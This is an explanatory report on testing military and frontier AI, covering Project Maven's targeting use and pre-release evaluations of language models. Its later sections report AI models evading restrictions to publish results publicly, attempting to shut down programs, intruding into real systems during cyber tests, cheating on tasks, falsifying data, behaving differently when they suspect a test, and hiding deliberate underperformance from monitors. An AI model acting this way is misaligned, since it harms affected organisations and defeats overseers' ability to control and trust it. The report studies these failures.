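The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined five agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2020. It found that the team monitored its contractors properly and inspected the algorithms' performance at each round of fielding and testing. But the team had never formally written down its metrics and procedures, which increased the risk of lapses as the project grew and staff left. The team produced written procedures during the evaluation. The evaluation did not assess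 whether the software was accurate enough for its job. The Inspector General's 2019 evaluation of Maven itself is classified.

Cukor seems to have chosen early fielding deliberately. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, Manson (2026) writes that he pushed the military to use "minimally tested systems in hot wars". He believed only battlefield use would improve the software and teach troops to trust it.

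### Why did the risk seem acceptable?

The argument for fielding Maven before full testing was reasonable for its first use. AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Much of the analysts' work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into spreadsheets, and nobody looked at most of the data the drones collected. The boxes the software drew on the screen might draw attention to things that would otherwise go unseen, and an analyst might lose a few seconds when one was wrong.

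This argument depended on analysts checking the software's results, which is a much better safeguard against false alarms than against misses. Analysts can remove a false alarm by looking at the box the software drew, but to find an object it missed, they have to watch the rest of the video, which is the work the software was supposed to reduce.

The check also depends on how much analysts trust the software. Early users trusted it so little that some switched it off, and the project sent experienced drone analysts to win them over. A few successes helped. During one live raid, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. On another occasion, a shepherd walked into view just before a drone strike. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice him, and the strike was called off in time. When the team later ran Maven on the same footage, it detected the man in less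 than a second.

These are good reasons to keep such software running beside an analyst. But a commander can't use them to estimate how often the software would miss another shepherd, because people remember its successes and may never find out about its misses.

Supporters also argued that people would die if the military waited. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one Maven team member wrote that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. The strike had not used Maven, and the claim would be stronger if someone had run the software on that footage. For the MRAP, planners could count the troops that bombs were killing each month, but nobody had a similar count of deaths that better video analysis would have prevented.

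The main weakness in the case for early fielding was that the task soon changed. In July 2017 Cukor said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Manson writes that Cukor and his backers had intended from the outset to use it to help target people and objects. Officials could accept 60 percent accuracy for counting cars, but they needed to reassess that figure before using the results to plan strikes.

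### From drone video to targeting

By 2018 Maven was in use at more than 60 sites. Google, an early supplier, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested. But the team kept using Google's algorithms, first under the existing contract and then with another company maintaining them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work.

Meanwhile, Cukor was working with several organisations on a platform to display Maven's detections alongside other intelligence. The version by Palantir, a data analysis company, became Maven Smart System. In late 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began using exercises to turn Maven into a targeting tool. In the first exercise, the software had to find an inflatable tank in the open at the corps' base, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

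Less than two years later, the corps was using Maven to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, as many as 267 in a day. The project had to narrow more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for the war. Long afterwards, the software still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. An analyst searching an area 10 kilometres by 10 would have 1,000 false alarms to dismiss, which would take almost three hours at ten seconds each.

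The current platform also lets an operator select a detected target, compare the aircraft or weapons available by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack and watch the result, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Language models help users search documents, look for patterns and draft possible courses of action. CSIS distinguishes this platform from Maven, the wider programme, which also produces the image-recognition models.

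Until 2026 the language model was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It also told contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. A replacement model might make different mistakes even if the interface stayed the same, so it would need its own tests.

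### Is Maven better than a human analyst?

In the best-known public comparison, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, whose accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, according to Bloomberg figures republished by Nordot. These figures are probably out of date, and they don't measure speed or separate missed tanks from false alarms.

The percentages don't measure how well soldiers and software do together, either. If they are shares of tanks found, and soldiers and software miss tanks independently, the two would together miss 0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4 percent of tanks and find about 94 percent. In practice, snow or camouflage is likely to hinder both, which would lower the total. If soldiers looked only where the software had drawn a box, they could find at most 60 percent, fewer than they would find without the software.

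CSIS says the platform can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or judgement. Its main evidence is a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. This is a large saving in labour, but CSIS gives no error rate for either group.

### Can people check thousands of targets?

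The Army Times article reports that the system might let a small team examine 1,000 targets an hour. If all 20 people in the corps' cell did nothing else, each target would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. One officer told Manson he agreed with the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

More accurate software can still let more errors through if people use it for more targets and check it less carefully. Here is an invented example:

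| | Early use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per day | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 10% | 5% |
| Share of errors that people catch | 95% | 80% |
| Errors that get through per day | 5 | 50 |

The software's error rate has halved, but ten times as many errors get past the checkers. To see whether this is happening, supervisors could insert known errors into the outputs and record how many the checkers catch.

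An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. According to CSIS, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later put the total at 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These figures don't show how many of the targets were correct.

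Maven's user base also grew during the war, from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps expanded its licence on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the Coast Guard plans to adopt the platform too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Stanley told Croxton (2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. This saves analysts from switching between screens, but a mistake in the shared picture can now reach far more people.

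On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, with its own long-term budget, by the end of September. He wrote that the change would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear lines of accountability, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). When he gave the order, American forces had been using Maven in the war with Iran for more than a week.

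Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher who has studied Maven, thinks the looser arrangements helped it succeed. She says in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that it would not have grown as it did if it had become a program of record earlier. She also blames its informal status for the lack of formal training.

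### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile struck a primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Iranian officials said at least 175 people died, most of them children (The New York Times, 2026). Two officials said a preliminary American military inquiry had found that the United States carried out the strike (The Intercept, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). The military then opened a formal investigation (The Public's Radio). More than 120 days after the strike, the Pentagon had not formally released any findings (AP, 2026).

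Most of the evidence suggests that old information caused the strike. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school building a military target because the site had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. The school had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and it had playgrounds and brightly painted walls. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but that the analyst's note was missed and the military's systems did not share information.

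The claim that AI chose the school remains unproven. Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error on the target list. Military Times reported that former military officials blamed people rather than AI, saying that humans maintained the outdated data Maven received. If they are right, Maven may have passed on the bad entry without any error in its image recognition. Amnesty International USA wants the investigation to examine the use of AI. It says Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

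Testing how well Maven recognises buildings would not have exposed this kind of error, because the software can correctly detect a building that the database wrongly lists as military. Testers would have to enter outdated records and see whether anyone catches them before approving a strike. A person who only checks the coordinates against the same database will approve the wrong building, but one who looks at a recent image may notice the playground.

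## When can use in the field replace testing beforehand?

Use in the field can replace some testing beforehand if people notice failures, each failure does little harm, and developers can fix or withdraw the system quickly. Maven nearly met these conditions when analysts used it to count cars, and early updates improved it within days. It met fewer of them once commanders used it to plan strikes. In 2026 the Pentagon adopted early use and rapid feedback as its general approach to AI. OpenAI has long defended a similar approach.

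### Why learn from use at all?

Testing everything before fielding makes the most sense for equipment that is expensive to change, such as trucks. It is less important for software, because a developer can correct a program and send it to every user the same day.

The Defense Innovation Board (2018), a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, urged the department to take advantage of this difference. It recommended giving troops the simplest useful version within months, a notional "70%" solution, and adding functions every few weeks. The board also objected to holding software back until operational testers had certified the finished product. It wanted software tested earlier, not less, with automated tests throughout development.

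Test ranges also leave out many real-world conditions. The Duke jammer struggled in Iraq's crowded airwaves even after months of extra tests. And users do things that designers don't plan for. For example, jammer crews switched off their jammers to talk on the radio.

Large numbers of users can find faults that a small test team would probably miss. Suppose a software fault appears on average once in 5,000 hours of use. Twenty testers working eight hours a day for 20 days have a 47 percent chance of seeing it in their 3,200 hours. If 10,000 people then use the software for an hour each on the first day, they will run into the fault twice on average.

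### Small releases and continuous tests

The Pentagon has had a separate route for buying software since 2020. Its instruction of 2 October 2020, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *New defense policy released for Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), requires programmes to deliver new capabilities at least once a year and encourages more frequent updates.

According to DAU's *Software Acquisition*, government and company developers work in joint teams and keep users involved throughout. They start with a minimum viable product, a simple early version that shows them what users need. If that version isn't good enough for operations, they develop a first release that is. For applications, DAU says, that release must reach an operational environment within a year of when money is first spent on the software.

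Automated tests make frequent releases safer because a computer can rerun thousands of them after every change. When a user reports a fault, developers can add a test that reproduces it and run that test on every later version. The existing tests catch repairs that break something else.

Under Department of Defense guidance, programmes are to involve testers early and combine contractor and government tests as far as practicable. They must also monitor software for security problems after release, and DAU notes that the standards for safety-critical software still apply. The department's manual for testers, *DoDM 5000.96* (2024), sets procedures for operational and live fire testing of software, so deployment under the pathway does not replace either.

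In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations that would bring more of these practices to other weapons. Testers would help write each programme's purchasing strategy and test successive versions instead of waiting for a finished design. They would use digital twins, which are computer models of a particular system, to try more conditions than a test range can offer. Programmes would also sign agreements with users on how testers will collect users' opinions throughout the programme.

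GAO found that nearly half of the programmes it reviewed had not asked testers for advice on their purchasing strategy. This can cause delays later. Air Force testers said that negotiating with a contractor for data and models had sometimes taken an extra year. Air Force officials also said that testers had traditionally held back their findings until the final report was signed, which delayed repairs.

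The Pentagon agreed with seven of the recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the one on user agreements because its programmes already consult sailors when they plan tests. GAO replied that this was not a process for getting sailors' opinions throughout testing. GAO took its practices from leading companies, few of whose products have to work under enemy attack. But its proposals would add testing and involve more users during development, and they do not depend on sending untested weapons to war.

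### How many failures does a lesson cost?

Suppose developers release software with a fault that no test has looked for. If one report is enough to make them act, then on average

failures before the fix = 1/q + n × r × t

The terms are:

- q, the share of failures that someone notices and reports
- n, the number of uses per day
- r, the share of uses in which the fault causes a failure
- t, the number of days between the first report and the fix or withdrawal

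The 1/q term counts failures up to and including the first one reported. The rest counts failures that happen while developers respond. Multiplying the total by the average harm per failure gives the harm done by learning about the fault from use.

Here are some invented examples, all with a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 uses:

| Situation | Share of failures reported | Uses per day | Days to fix | Failures before the fix |
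|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software with obvious failures | 50% | 10,000 | 2 | 22 |
| Software with failures that are hard to see | 1% | 10,000 | 2 | 120 |
| Equipment that mechanics must refit | 50% | 10,000 | 200 | 2,002 |
| Software released to a few users first | 50% | 100 | 2 | 2.2 |

A small first release is the way to learn from use with the fewest failures, but at least one failure must still happen, and more will if people overlook some. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm a failure can do, which is slight if the system mislabels something in a car count but can include killing a family if it picks the wrong target.

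Some failures are also much easier to detect than others. A crew notices a dead radio at once, but an analyst may never learn that Maven missed an object.

A report then has to reach someone who is willing to act on it. The seller is often best placed to repair a fault, but it could lose the next contract if the list of failures is long. Government sponsors can have a similar conflict of interest, as the bomb organisation did when it left unfavourable data unanalysed. Someone other than the seller, and preferably other than the sponsor, should therefore keep the record. The test office could do this for some weapons, but GAO found in June 2026 that the office's remaining staff had more work than they could handle.

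Early use must also resemble later use. The formula treats r as fixed, but a fault that is rare in one place may be common in another, as Maven's move to the jungle showed. Months of using Maven to count cars also could not show how well people would check its results while choosing targets. When the place, the task or the users change, developers need to go back to a small release and do more tests.

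### Rare disasters and hostile manipulation

Suppose a system causes a disaster once in a million uses. A trial of 10,000 uses would have a 99 percent chance of ending without one. If the military then used the system a million times a day, it could expect about one disaster a day. Even after 10,000 uses without a disaster, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 3,300.

A larger trial would give better evidence, but it would expose more people to the danger. Testers avoid this by causing the rare event on purpose, as they do in live fire testing. They can test software the same way, with staged emergencies or corrupted and outdated records, before anyone depends on it.

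Enemy interference is harder to learn about from field use because the enemy decides when it happens. Suppose a pattern painted on a tank makes image-recognition software overlook the tank. The pattern might never appear in a year of ordinary patrols, then appear on every enemy tank on the first day of a battle. An enemy who discovered the weakness earlier would have good reason to keep it secret. If developers retrain the software on corrections from the field, an infiltrator could also supply false ones.

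Testers therefore need to attack the software themselves before release. They won't think of every attack, so monitoring still matters, but a year without incident in the field is weak evidence that a system can withstand an enemy.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made speed the main aim of military AI. In his memo, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he ordered the department to arrange with AI companies for the newest models to be ready to deploy within 30 days of their public release, and to treat this as a primary criterion when buying models. He wanted feedback from users "within days not years".

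The memo also calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, permission to operate software, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth counted testing rules among the obstacles, though it could also mean removing obstacles that hold up tests. In a speech that month, quoted by Air University, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

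A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement except those set by statute, so it cannot cancel the operational tests that the law requires before a major weapon enters full production. But many detailed rules on testing software come from the Pentagon's own instructions, and the board could presumably waive those.

Hegseth's justification was that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The memo does not estimate either risk, and which is greater must depend on the job. The strategy covers a chatbot service for three million staff as well as AI agents that would help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. A month's delay in getting a better writing assistant does little harm, as do most of its mistakes. For strikes, both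 delay and error could kill people, so officials would need to compare the two risks case by case.

The 30-day target leaves some time to learn from public use, which may expose a new model's faults within days. But Hegseth wanted a wait of at most 30 days, so it could be shorter. Officers also learn little from public use about how a model performs military tasks, because ordinary customers do not ask it to compare drone video with a target list.

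The strategy's measures of success are another weakness. Hegseth ordered officials to track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Use and mission effects will be the main basis for deciding which projects keep their funding. He did not order officials to count errors. Failures may show up in the figures for mission effects, but a team that needs high usage to keep its funding has little reason to look for them.

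### Testing in the June 2026 directive

President Trump's directive of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), requires "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing, for AI across the military and intelligence agencies. These agencies must ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The directive defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions. The robustness requirement addresses the danger that later use will differ from early use.

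The directive gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. A plan for computing facilities, due a month earlier, was to include a test range for AI if Congress provided the money. The Pentagon also had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

The same 120-day deadline applied to new procedures for buying the most advanced models quickly, so agencies could start buying faster before they had standard tests. The directive does not set a score that a model must reach or require the test office to confirm the results. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the directive as requiring agencies to test systems before deployment, monitor them in use and be able to cut them off when something goes wrong. It adds that the value of such a standard depends on the means to verify it.

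Another provision could slow repairs. Under the directive, agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from losing a tool mid-mission because of a dispute with its supplier. But a company that discovers a dangerous fault would also need approval before withdrawing the model, so the government needs someone who can approve an urgent change within hours.

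Companies may also find it harder to notice faults. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Users on those networks can't post a strange answer online for others to examine, and the company that made the AI may not be allowed to see it.

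### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI models and using the results to correct them and prepare the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases its case for this approach on a view of how AI progresses. If an AI system suddenly went from solving toy problems to changing the world, developers would have learned little about it from earlier models, and could only practise for that moment by treating weak models with exaggerated caution. OpenAI gives this as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2, an early text generator.

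The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, similar enough that lessons from one apply to the next. On this view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" because real use shows how people misuse a model and where its safeguards fail, and gradual releases give society time to adapt.

OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools made by the model instead of the model itself. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, adds in *Our principles* (2026) that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and promises to "learn quickly and course-correct".

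Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, disputes the company's account of its history. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), he argued that the cautious release of GPT-2 was itself iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one. Altman later gave an account closer to Brundage's, crediting GPT-2 with leading OpenAI to that strategy. The GPT-2 release shows that a company can learn from use without giving a new model to everyone at once.

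The argument depends on progress coming in small enough steps and on each model's failures being mild enough to learn from. Steady progress does not guarantee mild failures, because a model only slightly better than the last could be the first able to help someone carry out a rare and disastrous attack.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had checked before release:

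| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Stored tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety tests, mainly for misuse and high-stakes questions | No specific check for sycophancy |
| Trial conversations by expert staff | Some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update |

The experts' unease was a warning, but OpenAI discounted it. They had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Managers had to choose between a vague objection and good numbers, and they chose the numbers, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

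OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained in public, and VentureBeat (2025) reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the release began.

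Restoring the old model was much faster than any repair to an MRAP, but the fault had already reached a very large number of people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed. Neither of OpenAI's accounts estimates how many people the update harmed.

The trial with a few users missed the fault because people who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up, which made the fault look like a success. Learning from use had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and it believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The other changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone, much as the jammers and radios had passed their separate tests.

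OpenAI could have tested for this fault before release. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). Testers could have asked the model the same question twice, once as someone who believed a claim and once as someone who rejected it, and checked whether it agreed both times. After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement.

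### A smaller release in 2026

OpenAI followed its own doctrine more closely with a model built to work alone for long periods, letting a limited group of staff use it under monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. Lessons from previous models did not fully apply, because those models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, while this one often looked for a way around it.

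Even a small, monitored release can have effects that its developer can't reverse. In one case, the model was supposed to post its results only on an internal messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restrictions, then published the results on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but outside researchers had already seen and used the results.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that judges a whole series of actions rather than each one alone. When it replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI rated all the actions they missed as low severity, including an attempt to shut down every program the model could reach on its machine, which failed only because the command timed out. An outside reviewer might have rated that attempt as more severe. The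 company then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

### When a test reaches the real world

Testing before release can itself cause harm outside the test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it.

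The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. It began searching only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two affected organisations the company had reached had detected the intrusion.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its checks before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. It has since added tests based on the incidents, and METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI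 Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

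## How long are frontier AI models tested before release?

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. Both were frontier models, among the most capable of their time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI didn't say how long each GPT-4 tester had access. Most of the testing periods published for 2025 and 2026 run from three days to four weeks, and some testers said they lacked time for a full assessment.

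### From training to release

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and can start testing before the final version is ready. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main kinds of test. A system card is an AI company's report on how it tested a model and what it found.

Capability evaluations measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. In one, Astra correctly answered 56 percent of 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, while human virologists averaged 22 percent. Refusals can distort such scores. Astra declined to answer many of the 60 questions in a test on the stages of creating a biological threat, and it scored 63 percent, below the experts' 80 percent. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. Testers can reduce this problem by using a "helpful-only" version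 of the model, which developers have not trained to refuse.

A single capability test can take more than a day. OpenAI asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and build a working attack. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that the copy of the browser it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

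Alignment tests check whether a model stays within the limits people set for it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehaviour, or about 630 per million tasks. It flagged 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that its staff's tasks differ from its customers', so the result does not directly measure risk after release.

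Red-teamers attack the model and its safeguards, looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, works for many forbidden requests. Companies train the model to refuse and also add classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous requests and block the answers. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in Astra and then worked to block them. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

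System cards are often unfinished on release day. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 received its first corrections after two days.

### How long did outside testers have?

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, has the fullest list of testing periods and quotes documents from the companies and testers. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list leaves out models with no published testing period, so it may not be typical of the industry. The table combines the list with later documents.

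| Model | Release | Outside testers' access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruitment from August 2022 | Time per tester not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | "A number of weeks" | No view of the model's inner workings |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR, 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR, from 10 July | No assessment of alignment or misuse |
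| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, 8 days from 13 November | None listed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo, from 24 January; UK institute, 3 working days | No formal assessment from Apollo |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, 2 to 9 April | Biology only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR, dates not stated | No reliable measure of capability |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo, 3 days, dates not stated | Too little time for strong conclusions |

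METR evaluates how well models work on their own, and SecureBio studies biological risks. METR received GPT-4.5 a week before release and did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. In September 2025, Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice".

GPT-5 had the longest documented testing period among recent models. METR received it on 10 July, four weeks before release, and spent three weeks on the evaluation. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. METR had 20 business days with GPT-5 before its release, while the UK institute had three with Opus 4.6.

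Google is the hardest of the three companies to compare. Its only model on miclchen's list, which runs to April 2026, is Gemini 1.5 Pro. Testers used a checkpoint from February 2024, the month Google announced the model, so some of their "number of weeks" of testing may have come after the announcement.

The testing periods in the table vary by tester as well as by year, so they do not show a steady decline. SecureBio can run an existing set of biology questions in a few days, while Apollo may have to design new experiments for each model.

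### What the testers could not establish

Apollo first received a version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release, but spent less time than that testing it. It decided that the further experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment.

In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning-effort setting, Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 51 percent of samples. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would also get a good score. Because of this suspicion and the short time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

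The UK institute did not complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring while carrying out long tasks. It said limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

More testing time would not have solved every problem. METR (2026) tried to measure how long software tasks could take a human before GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell to 50%. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. A longer test with the same tasks would have produced more cheating, so METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on.

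Outside testers also depend on the companies they examine. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access and let it use their models for free. OpenAI had the right to review the GPT-5.6 Sol report and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said it had not changed any conclusions, but it also said the public should not treat its work as formal oversight.

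A company can refuse to give outside testers access. Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026. Neither side explained why. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during its tests, and Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations, which may be part of the reason. Other outsiders did test the underlying model, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings agreed with its own view that the model posed a low risk of speeding up AI research.

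Some outside work is published only after a model's release. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the model was released. METR had read an unredacted copy of the report, so it could give the public more information than the report alone did.

### Can faster tests make up for less time?

The companies' best reply is that a day of testing now covers far more than it did in 2023. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra took 200,000 hours of computing on a standard graphics chip, the equivalent of running a single chip for 23 years. The estimate includes the computing for the model under attack but not for the AI attackers. OpenAI also says its attackers now find more with the same amount of computing.

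More computing shortens only part of the work. If a test takes d days to design, w days to run on one machine and a days to analyse, then with c machines

total time = d + w/c + a

If designing a test takes 10 days, running it takes 10 and analyzing the results takes 5, the total is 25 days with one machine and 15.1 days with 100. More machines can't bring the total below 15 days because they shorten only the running time. Apollo's problem with Opus 4.6 was test design, so more machines would have helped little.

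AI can also shorten test design and analysis, and OpenAI already uses models to generate attacks and judge the results. But some automated judges are easy to fool. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a coding test and hide it, the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system caught about 2 percent of cases.

Companies can also give testers early checkpoints, as Anthropic has done with government researchers. Testers then have time to prepare their experiments, and developers have time to fix the problems they find. However, results from an early checkpoint may not apply to the final model, since further training can change its behaviour. Ideally, testers would have several weeks with early checkpoints and then a shorter period to repeat their tests on the final model. Published access dates often don't show whether testers had access to both.

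Even with longer access before release, testers would not see what happens during development. METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide its faults, and that testers can't rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Claude Mythos Preview and staged release

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to a limited group of cybersecurity defenders and companies that maintain critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone eventually, once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

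This resembled a small first release of military equipment, but its purpose was to let defenders find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. Trusted defenders have little reason to attack the model's safeguards as a criminal would, so their use is weak evidence of how well those safeguards would hold up if the public had access.

Anthropic therefore needed separate tests for the public version. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and ITPro quotes the company as saying that more than 1,000 hours of searching had produced no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if attackers needed only 330 hours on average to find one, which a large criminal group could put in within a week, a 1,000-hour search would still have about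 a 5 percent chance of finding none, assuming finds come at random.

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to trusted partners as Mythos 5, with fewer. Three days later the American government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

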